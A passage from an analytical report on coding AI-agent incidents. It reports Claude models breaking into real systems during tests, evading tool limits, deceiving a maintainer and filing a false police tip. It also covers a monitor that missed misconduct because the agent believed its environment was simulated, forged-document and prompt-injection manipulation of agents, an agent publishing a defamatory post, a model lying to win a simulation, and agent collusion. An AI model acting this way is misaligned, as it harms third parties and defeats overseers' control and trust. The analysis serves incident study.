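By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions that did limit them to the supplied vulnerability. Two of the milder behaviours in Anthropic's October disclosure fall between these cases, because a technical barrier is evidence of a limit even if nobody has stated it. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

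A missing instruction does not excuse the agent, though. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that a model with alignment training would need that instruction. Nobody hiring a human tester would think to forbid inventing a witness statement. A coder who holds the agent to such unwritten limits has to decide what the agent should have known, and coders will probably disagree about that more than about whether it broke a written rule.

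A developer can make the question more precise by resampling with the missing instruction added and seeing what changes. Opus 4.7 stopped every time it had a clear prohibition, so the missing instruction explains much of what it did. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A better prompt would have helped with Mythos 5, but its effect would have had a long time to wear off in a run of almost 1,900 actions.

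With this distinction, the events can be classified as follows:

| Event | Relevant limit in the instructions | Main label | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company | None on targets | AI failure | It recognised a real company and did not check whether it had permission |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | None on targets | AI failure | Stronger evidence of a real network did not change its actions |
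| Research model breaks into a company | None on targets | AI failure and integration harm | It misread the evidence, but gave up when it had a way to do so |
| Opus 4.6 breaks into a machine | None on targets | Integration harm | The command for abandoning the task did not work |
| Mythos 5 deceives a maintainer in AISI's test | None on deception | AI failure | It went beyond the task even in runs with a legitimate route |
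| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | A list of bans that left out forms | Integration harm | Its task was to try things out on random live pages |
| Agents file visa applications | Unclear | Integration harm, provisionally | The practice environments failed to load |

The tip is the most debatable entry. Anthropic says Claude submitted the form "when it should not have", which treats the submission as the model's error, and AI failure is a reasonable second label because the page made its subject obvious. But filling in a form with invented details is a normal example task on a practice page, and Anthropic chose to run the exercise on live pages selected at random. It has since switched off live internet access for internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. One could also argue that a false lead in a murder case is "destructive", in which case the model did break an instruction.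 The git rule in the PocketOS case was open to the same kind of argument.

The visa label would change if the agents had an instruction to stay inside the practice environments. Submitting a real form would then depart from that instruction, and AI failure would be the main label.

The Opus 4.6 case raises the problem of what counts as the AI system, because the broken command belonged to Anthropic's harness. A coder who includes the harness in the system would have to call the malfunction an AI failure, even though the model was trying to stop. That label would imply that the model needed retraining, when it was the command that needed repair. Integration harm is the better label, but the model also failed to consider who owned the machine, and that failure deserves a second label.

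Failure of human oversight should be recorded alongside the main label for all four break-ins, and it fits them better than it fitted the deleted databases. Crane had nine seconds to intervene, whereas Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 made well over a thousand attempts and detours before its package went online, so a person or a monitor could have stopped it. AISI's staff ended all their runs within an hour of a security alert about unusual traffic on 28 July, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

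However, monitoring might not have worked. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Here the agent's error would have caused the oversight failure, so a coder could not treat the two as independent.

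### Records that only the developer had

Nobody outside Anthropic reported any of the four break-ins. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. A database that depends on journalism would have had no record of them if Anthropic had not searched its own files.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Those incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts scanned.

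The scan is good evidence that such break-ins were rare in Anthropic's records, but it relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models. It also provides little evidence about milder cases. A month later, Anthropic disclosed the police tip and the visa applications.

Public records have been slow to reflect the change in explanation. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry, attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the September assessment but still concludes that the environment had misled the model and "the model believed it", which Anthropic had just called into question. The AI Incident Database's page *Claude* lists the Opus 4.7 case as Incident 1627 and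 dates it 30 July, the day of the disclosure, although the earliest case disclosed in July happened in April.

The evidence for adding AI failure to the July label came from a closer reading of the transcripts, replays of the models, analysis of their internal activations and knowledge of how Anthropic had trained them. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, but outsiders would need access to the model to repeat the experiments.

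METR is in a better position because Anthropic signed an agreement with it for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The agreement initially covered eight weeks, gave METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and allowed employees to share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would be able to use internal systems much as employees do.

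That investigation is separate from the work METR published on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's general claims about risk, using only its internal risk report. The terms allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but it made no redactions. The reviewers did not have the transcripts, so they could not confirm or correct the explanation of the break-ins.

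## Agents left to run for weeks: harm without a single decisive error

In Anthropic's test of Mythos 5, most of the harm came from one step, uploading a malicious package. Other agents have worked for weeks with little supervision and caused harm in ways that are harder to classify, because someone classifying the harm could name several causes, none of them clearly the main one. One agent ran an office vending business until its customers persuaded it to charge nothing. Another wrote code for open-source projects and published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its work.

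### A shop that stopped charging

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a Claude model they called Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month, in which the shop lost money. Claudius had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it could look for suppliers, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Employees persuaded it to offer discount codes and sometimes to give goods away. When one employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the 25% employee discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

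Anthropic later let reporters at The Wall Street Journal run the same test in their newsroom. Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, summarises the newspaper's experience. Claudius started with $1,000 and answered to a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. At first a person approved its orders, but later it could place orders of up to $80 by itself. The concessions came in stages:

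1. Claudius turned down outrageous requests, including one for a PlayStation 5.
2. Its Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. After some 140 messages, the reporter Katherine Long persuaded it to hold a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All" in which everything was free.
3. Another journalist convinced it that charging at any time broke the newspaper's policy, and prices dropped to zero. Others got it to order wine, a live fish and the PlayStation.
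4. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion.
5. Long produced forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Seymour resisted at first, then gave in, and everything was free again.

The test ended after three weeks. Wilkins reports that Claudius was about $1,000 in debt, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports losses of more than $1,000. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 spending limit, so either a person approved that order or the limit failed. Wilkins does not explain which.

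Anthropic's shop did better in its second phase, according to the company's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025). Newer models ran the shop with better tools, and new prompts made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Seymour's contribution is doubtful. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour was introduced, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so better software does not explain all of the improvement.

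*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run the office machine much better. It also describes a newer agent that about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, but it lost track of orders when dozens of requests arrived at once and recorded purchases it had not made. Larger shops are harder to run. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) describes one that had no customers and was losing money fast.

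Newer models can also fail in the opposite direction, by prospering at their rivals' expense. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made a record profit of $11,182 in a simulated vending competition by lying and breaking 11 agreements.

### Five places to put the cause

A coder could place the cause of the newsroom losses at five points, and most of them lead to a different category.

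| Point in the run | What happened | Category if the cause lies here |
|---|---|---|
| Initial set-up | A model trained to be helpful had to run a business | Integration harm |
| Outsiders' persuasion | Journalists invented a policy and forged documents | Attack on an AI system |
| Accumulated context | Long chat histories may have crowded out the rules | AI failure |
| Missed check | Seymour accepted the forgery, and the people in charge let the test continue | AI failure or failure of human oversight |
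| Final act | Claudius set prices to zero and ordered the goods | AI failure |

The case for integration harm is stronger than it looks, given that the instructions asked for a profit. Anthropic suspects that many of the errors arose because the models were trained to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This trait suits an assistant but loses money when the model is running a shop.

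"Attack" fits the forged documents well, because customers may ask for a lower price but have no authority to suspend the chief executive. But the journalists had been invited as testers, so they hardly intended harm in the usual sense. Hoffmann's attack category already includes many experiments, but the AI Incident Database might reject the case because it was a test, even though the money was real.

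The evidence for the third point is thin. The Decoder mentions an overloaded context window (more text than the model can process at once) only as a possible explanation. Anthropic had anticipated this problem in the first phase and given Claudius a note-taking tool.

The missed check is hard to classify under the older scheme because the supervisor, Seymour, was also an AI agent. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, in Anthropic's view, shared many of its blind spots. "Failure of human oversight" can apply only to the people who let the business continue, and they were running a test to see what would go wrong.

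### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent work continuously through its own accounts. Matplotlib requires a person to take part in new contributions, and Shambaugh had prepared this task for beginners. The agent published a 1,100-word post that attacked him and contained made-up facts, then linked to it in the discussion of the rejected change. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

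Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who called the project "a kind of social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog about it often. The operator supervised it only through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

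The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing a "not", given the denials around it. After complaints arrived, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes an apology that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

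OpenClaw agents have a personality file, SOUL.md, which they read at the start of each session and may rewrite. Rathbun's version described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down or let anyone intimidate it when it was right. The file also had a rule against being "an asshole", which most people would say the agent broke. The operator could not tell when the line about standing down was added. In a passage quoted by a Hacker News commenter, the operator assumes that "configuration drift" occurred through Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

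Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The public activity record shows 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out direction from the operator, who could have messaged the agent at any time. Any such messages are not public.

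The table takes its early dates from Longterm Wiki.

| When | What happened | Category if the cause lies here |
|---|---|---|
| From 31 January | The operator sets up the agent and tells it to respond without asking | Integration harm, or misuse if the operator wanted attacks |
| Soon afterwards | The agent uses Moltbook and may rewrite its personality file | AI failure, or attack if someone there planted the lines |
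| 10–11 February | Shambaugh rejects the code | None, because he was applying the project's rules |
| Eight hours into the run | The agent publishes the post, and nobody reviews it first | AI failure or failure of human oversight |
| The next six days | The operator leaves the agent running | Failure of human oversight |

The category "failure of human oversight" fits this case well, because the agent flagged comments to its operator and the operator told it to stop asking. The operator made this decision about approval before the attack, so the failure was not a lapse of attention during it.

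### Goal drift and goal hijacking

Both timelines leave open whether the agent changed course by itself or was redirected. The network equipment company Cisco draws this distinction in its taxonomy of AI risks. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* classes a case as goal drift only if the agent pursues a materially different objective without an identifiable external instruction. The agent may add unauthorised work, adopt another goal or let its constraints weaken over a long session. If a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduces the new direction, the case is goal hijacking. This category combines prompt injection and jailbreaks, which Cisco used to list separately but found difficult to tell apart.

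Most of the newsroom case is hijacking. Long argued for the free promotion and forged the board's documents, and another journalist supplied the false policy, so each change of direction came from an identifiable person. A coder will probably not find a decisive message among Long's 140, since leaving out any one of them might not have changed the outcome, but leaving out the whole conversation would have. It makes more sense to treat everything one person wrote in pursuit of one aim as a single external instruction.

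The discounts in Anthropic's office are harder to classify. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3. One customer asks for the 25% employee discount, which lowers the price to $2.25 and leaves a small profit. The next asks for the same discount and another 15% off for buying several, which lowers the price to $1.91 per drink, below cost. Neither customer asked the shop to lose money, and customers are free to ask for discounts in any shop. But if the agent keeps granting such requests for a few weeks, it is in effect trying to please its customers instead of making a profit.

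That is a materially different objective, which suggests drift, but the requests that led to it could be found and listed by a coder, as would be expected with hijacking. Cisco wants its categories applied to the full trajectory rather than a single message. A coder who does this can see that the objective changed but can't determine from that alone who introduced the change.

To tell drift from hijacking, a coder could ask whether the agent would have met the same pressure in ordinary use. Shops routinely get requests for discounts, so an agent that cannot hold its prices against them has drifted. An agent that obeys forged board documents has been hijacked, because running a shop does not normally involve them. Some cases would still be unclear, because Anthropic's employees were unusually persistent customers and some of them pressed Claudius for fun.

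Cisco separates the two categories partly because they call for different controls, but in the vending case the controls overlap more than that suggests. A checkout that blocked any price below cost would have stopped both the excessive discounts and the free promotion, whoever proposed them. Seymour set a minimum margin of 50% in Anthropic's shop, but only in a message to Claudius. Forgery does need a separate control, such as a way for the agent to confirm a document with the people who supposedly issued it.

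How to classify the OpenClaw agent's case depends on how the combative lines got into one file. If the operator wrote them, the agent acted on the personality it was given, which is not drift. If the agent added them during its own revisions, the case looks like drift. It would be hijacking if a Moltbook post told agents to adopt such lines, but not if the agent only picked up the tone of other agents' posts, since that involves no instruction. Shambaugh asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but what the operator later provided does not settle where the lines came from.

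Alternatively, the agent's objective may never have changed. Shaming a maintainer into accepting code would still serve the goal of contributing code, though nobody had authorised that method. Cisco has a third label, excessive agency, for an agent that exceeds its authority, and applies it to the Replit deletion. That label may fit this case better than drift or hijacking, but the operator had told the agent to respond without asking, so the limits of its authority are hard to establish.

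### One incident or many

The field's unsolved problems listed in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) include how to decide when a single incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or several. The paper quotes the OECD's definition, which allows a "series of events" to be one incident but gives no rule for where a series stops.

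Coding a long run as a whole works well for harm that accumulates. No single discount is serious enough for a database entry, and counting each one would produce more entries for an office refrigerator than for Anthropic's four break-ins. But a long run coded as a whole can end up with many labels. The newsroom test would be labeled as integration harm, attack, AI failure and perhaps failure of human oversight, which are four of Hoffmann's six categories, and a reader would learn little from them about what to change.

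Coding each event separately keeps the causes distinct but distorts the totals. The newsroom run contains at least three manipulations (the free promotion, the false policy and the forged documents), so it would add at least three attacks to a count in which the theft of a company's entire customer database might add one.

Wang and colleagues code the role people had at the moment of failure. In a run of several weeks, the coder has to choose that moment, and the role may have changed by then. Claudius needed approval for all its orders at first and later could place small ones without it. Both arrangements fall into the study's high-autonomy band, which includes agents whose proposals a person approves, so the code would not show that somebody had relaxed the approval requirement. The researchers used only two bands because incident reports rarely contain enough detail for more.

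A workable compromise is to keep one record per run, with a short list of turning points, each with its own label. A turning point would be an event that gave the agent a new instruction or permission, or gave a person enough information to stop it. In the newsroom, these would include the end of approval for small orders, the three manipulations and Seymour's attempt to restore prices. Researchers could then count runs and use the turning points to study causes. Coders would still disagree about what belongs on the list, but probably less than they would about a single cause for three weeks of events.

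Seymour's intervention could also divide the newsroom run into two incidents, but the same journalists were exploiting the same weakness in the same shop before and after it, which favours counting one. Cisco distinguishes a brief deviation that an agent corrects by itself from one that continues towards harm, and does not count a user's intervention as self-correction. Seymour's intervention was self-correction, followed by another failure, if the two agents formed one system. If Claudius alone was the system, it was stopped from outside.

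The attack on Shambaugh began fairly clearly when the post appeared. The agent was configured earlier, but the harm to him started with the post, so a coder can list the configuration as a cause and date the incident from the post. The end is less clear, because the agent published an apology within the same 59 hours but the attack stayed online.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the case in an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later retracted the article. If the purpose of a record is to identify who can prevent a repeat, the article belongs in a second incident linked to the first, because a different system invented the quotations and the site's editors were the ones who could have checked them. A but-for test alone would include the article, and anything that followed from it, in the first incident, because the article would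 not have existed without the agent's post.

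## Experiments with several agents: where responsibility is lost

Even with two agents in the newsroom vending test, it was hard to say whether Claudius or its supervisor, Seymour, was responsible for the losses. Researchers have also studied groups of agents in settings where the researchers can read every message, which people coding a public incident can almost never do.

Discussions of groups of agents tend to conflate three claims: that errors spread from one agent to another, that blame is hard to assign, and that some harm arises although no single agent malfunctioned. Each claim has a different implication for the older harm categories. If errors merely spread, someone coding the incident can still label where the trouble began. If blame is hard to assign, the labels may be sound, but coders can't apply them reliably. If no agent malfunctioned, the category "AI failure" doesn't apply.

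### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven systems in which several language-model agents share a task. In one of these systems, ChatDev, the agents play the staff of a software company. The researchers derived 14 failure modes and called the result MAST, for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It has three groups:

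- faults in the system's design, as when an agent disobeys the task description, repeats steps or loses the conversation history;
- inter-agent misalignment, as when an agent ignores another's input, withholds information or drifts off the task;
- faults in verification, as when no agent properly checks the result.

"Misalignment" here means that the agents fail to work together, not that their goals differ from their developers'. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the groups' shares as about 42%, 37% and 21%, based on an earlier version of the study. By that count, most failures were not in the interactions between agents. The misalignment group even includes a failure that can occur with a single agent, when it acts against its own stated reasoning.

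Human coders reached a very high kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 traces, fewer than 1% of the collection. They had the full logs, and they judged how a run failed, not who should have prevented it. A failed run usually meant a bad program or a wrong answer, so nobody was harmed.

MAST cannot replace a scheme that sorts by cause. *LumiMAS* (2025), a study of monitoring tools, matches several kinds of problems to MAST's modes. Task derailment can follow from a prompt injection, from false material that an attacker planted in an agent's memory, or from a hallucination (content the model made up). The label therefore covers both attacks and errors, and a coder has to find out separately whether somebody meant harm.

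In two trials, Cemri and colleagues raised success rates by 9.4% and 15.6% by redesigning how the agents were organised, and they concluded that better models alone would not remove these failures. Their evidence comes from models from 2025 or earlier, and it is unclear how many of the 14 failure modes remain common.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST's list of failure modes to groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view, which MAST classifies as a breakdown in communication. In another, later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, which MAST classifies as inadequate checking. But no single failure mode cleanly fitted a third case, in which agents seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of their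 estimates.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points to a larger gap. The agents MAST was based on shared a workspace and a central coordinating program. Agents that work for different principals and keep their data private fail in some ways that MAST doesn't cover, while some of MAST's failure modes, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise. Other modes change their meaning, because an act can be loyal to one principal and a failure for another. For example, an agent that hides its client's top price from the seller's agent is serving its client well, although the same act between teammates would be withholding information.

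### Naming the agent and the step

Even a coder who can describe a failure may not know which agent caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When to measure how hard it is to identify that agent. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems whose agents tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web.

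The researchers define the culprit by a but-for test. Suppose that agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t* of a failed run. The mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded once someone replaced it with the correct action and adjusted the later steps to match. Since a run can contain several decisive mistakes, the rule picks the earliest:

(i\*, t\*) = the decisive mistake (i, t) with the smallest t

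Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own answers and discussed those until everyone agreed, so some of the "correct" answers in the dataset were negotiated.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to a language model, GPT-4o, in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the mistake. Averaged over their four test settings, the results were:

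| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and the 14.2% accuracy in naming the step come from two different methods, though people often quote them together as the results of "the best method". The method that was best at naming the agent did worse than chance at naming the step. Accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. The Mythos 5 run that Anthropic investigated had far more. The methods did better on totals. In one system, all of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive mistakes most often.

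Using two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not consistently improve the results. The models in the study all date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably score higher. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* still relied on these figures in August 2026. The experts' doubts are more lasting evidence, because they were unsure even with complete logs and plenty of time.

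Part of the difficulty comes from asking which mistake came first. This convention produces a single answer and avoids blaming the last visible error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also stresses that blaming the last error confuses where someone noticed a problem with what caused it. But the convention ignores later mistakes. In the British visa case, applying it would always lead to the voice software and never to the staff who confirmed the software's accusations. It also covers only the agents in the system, so it leaves out supervisors, attackers and the company that set the permissions.

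### Six agents and twenty researchers

Failed searches harm no one, so they are a poor guide to what happens when agents have e-mail accounts and strangers can write to them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents running on OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They had memory, e-mail, control of their own virtual machines and accounts on the chat service Discord, where they could talk to one another.

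The clearest case of spreading from one agent to another began when a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to write a "constitution" with him. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit the text, added "holidays" with special rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained the rules without being asked. The researcher might therefore have been able to influence Jarvis through the document, but Shapira and colleagues describe no harmful action by Jarvis as a result.

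In a later test, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it to spread a made-up warning about a dangerous man. Ash e-mailed its whole mailing list, and within minutes several people were asking about the message. But one agent refused every attempt to make it broadcast malicious instructions to others. Caution also spread between agents when one called Doug told another, Mira, that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a stricter policy.

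All of this supports the claim that errors spread, but it is little evidence against the older categories. The constitution and the false warning both began with an outsider manipulating an agent, so a coder who traces the messages back to their source can classify both incidents as attacks.

The study also shows people misjudging causes even when the evidence is available to them. When two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange, their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then produced a real loop by telling two agents to answer each other's posts. Both agents did as they were told, and the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (units of text), a trivial amount.

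In another case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner e-mailed it a fictional password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail, so it reset its mail program instead, with her approval. This cut off the owner's access to e-mail through Ash but left the message on the provider's server. Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault: the researcher, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw and the company that trained the model. They don't choose between them. An agent outside the laboratory blamed Ash and put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, apparently unaware that the password belonged to the researcher who had asked for the deletion.

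These results do not show how often such incidents happen, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, needed only one success for a case study, and did not record every failed attempt. People also started most of the agents' actions, partly because OpenClaw's scheduling functions kept breaking down.

### Harm without a malfunction

The nine-day exchange is a mild example of agents doing as they were told and wasting resources together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, look for more serious ones. Their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, leaves out any risk that would arise in much the same way with one system. It distinguishes three kinds of failure by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

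- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents have the same goal but choose actions that do not fit together.
- **Conflict** occurs when agents' goals differ in part and they end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other.
- **Collusion** occurs when agents cooperate where they ought to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

To study miscoordination, the researchers ran a driving simulation with two versions of GPT-3.5. They had trained one to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed its own convention correctly. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions, the result shows that such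 failures are possible but not how common they are.

The example for conflict is GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. Among 15 models, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. This is weaker evidence of harm without malfunction, because an agent that helps empty the lake loses its own future catch. Poor planning by each agent could therefore explain the collapse, and a coder could reasonably classify it as an AI failure.

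Hammond and colleagues illustrate collusion with field data from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. In places with two competing stations, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28%. Such programs can learn to keep prices high because it is profitable, even if no developer intended it. Drivers lost money, although each program may have worked as its buyer hoped. *Colosseum* (2026) proposes a way to audit groups of language-model agents for collusion. OpenAI's test agents also cooperated where nobody wanted them to, but many had individually noted that they were breaking the limits of their task, so their case did involve malfunction.

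Integration harm is the older label that best fits the cars and the petrol stations. The label was easy to act on at Starbucks, where one company chose both the scheduling software and how to use it. At the petrol stations, each owner's program runs in a setting that includes a rival's program, which the owner does not control. Likewise, the American car suits American roads until it meets the Indian car. The label is accurate in both cases, but it does not identify anyone who can fix the problem alone.

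Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion might get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with the public's. They warn more generally that agents can each follow their principal's wishes faithfully and still produce a disaster together. The driving and petrol examples support a modest version of this warning, but neither comes close to a disaster.

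### A worked example: an order for gloves

Most work with several agents happens inside one organisation. Suppose the manager of a dental practice asks an agent to find a cheaper glove supplier and prepare an order.

1. The lead agent asks a sub-agent to compare suppliers.
2. The sub-agent reads a supplier's web page. Hidden text on the page tells AI systems to report that the supplier is certified and takes payment in advance to a particular account. The sub-agent includes both statements in its summary.
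3. A purchasing agent reads the summary and prepares a payment of €1,900.
4. The manager sees the supplier's name, the amount and a button marked "approve". She clicks it, and no gloves arrive.

A coder could label each link like this:

| Link | Label on its own | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | None | The request was sensible, though it set no rule for unknown suppliers |
| Reading the page | Attack on an AI system | An outsider's hidden text steered the sub-agent |
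| Writing the summary | AI failure | The sub-agent presented the supplier's claims as facts and left out their source |
| Preparing the payment | None, or AI failure if checking new suppliers was part of its job | The agent relied on material that its own team had supplied |
| Approval | Failure of human oversight, if the manager could have spotted the fraud | The screen did not show where the account number came from |

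The event as a whole is an attack, because only the person who wrote the hidden text intended harm, and the payment would not have gone out without that text. The other labels are worth keeping as contributing causes, because the practice can require a second check on new bank details, even though it can't stop strangers from writing malicious pages.

This answer depends on having all the logs. The purchasing agent's log shows a routine payment based on another agent's research, which looks like an AI failure or no failure. The approval record shows a manager approving the payment too quickly. Only the sub-agent's log can contain the hidden text, and only if someone kept what the agent read, as with EchoLeak. The authority test therefore has to trace the instruction back past the summary, because the outsider's account number seemed to the purchasing agent to come from inside the team.

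*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to describe such chains. It divides causes into system factors, such as a missing filter for suspicious input; contextual factors, such as a malicious page; and cognitive errors, such as an agent misunderstanding what it has read. With several agents, the coder has to classify the causes separately at each link. The misleading summary resulted from the sub-agent's cognitive error, but for the purchasing agent it is a contextual factor, because the bad information came from elsewhere.

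The rule from Who&When would attribute the failure to the sub-agent, assuming the delegation was not itself a mistake. The sub-agent is a useful place to start repairs, but the rule cannot attribute any responsibility to the fraudster.

Now suppose the page contains no hidden text, and an honest supplier has mistyped its account number. The agents pass on the number just as before, the manager clicks the same button, and the money goes missing. Because the error spreads the same way with or without an attack, a coder can't choose a label by looking at how it spreads.

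The approval step, the apparent safeguard in both versions, is open to automation bias, and Wang and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures includes human-in-the-loop bypass. Here, even an attentive manager would have needed to see where the account number came from.

### Old faults in new systems

A sceptic could say that these failures are familiar, and much of the evidence supports this. Software engineers have long dealt with programs that overwrite each other's data, retry a failed request forever or act on outdated information, and companies with departments that do not talk to each other. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 failures in working products, many of them runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. *MASLab* (2025) examined one particularly weak system and found that wrongly formatted output caused more than half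 of its errors on two of three benchmarks. Cemri and colleagues compare MAST's failures to those of badly structured organisations, in which capable people can still fail together.

The comparison is fair for causes, but not all of the usual remedies carry over. Engineers protect critical systems by running several copies and letting them vote, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes the same for language-model agents. Suppose each of five agents is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. If they all fail on the same inputs, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, but the vote makes its answer look more reliable.

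Doug and Mira, two agents running on the same model, relied on the same flawed check. A researcher wrote to both, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They correctly rejected the story, and one praised the other's judgement as "good redundancy". But both had confirmed their judgement by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine. If the warning had been true, both would have trusted the impostor. Human reviewers copy each other too, but an employer can at least choose people with different training.

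Messages between agents are also riskier than messages between ordinary programs, which usually have a fixed format. Planted text can redirect an agent, as the constitution redirected Ash. Employees can also be persuaded, so in this respect agents are more like an organisation than like software.

The older harm categories may not cover a fault even if the fault itself is old. Hoffmann's scheme has no label for a badly organised team of agents, so a coder has to choose between AI failure, which suggests that a model needs improving, and integration harm, which is closer but vague. The party who can prevent a repeat is usually whoever designed the hand-offs between the agents. At the dental practice, that is the company that sold the agents as a set. When the agents belong to different companies, as they would on the road or at competing petrol stations, there is no single designer. Legal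 rules can still settle who pays. Joint and several liability, for example, lets a victim claim the full damages from any one of the responsible parties. But preventing the next case would take a shared standard or a regulator.

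## Two studies that coded hundreds of agent incidents

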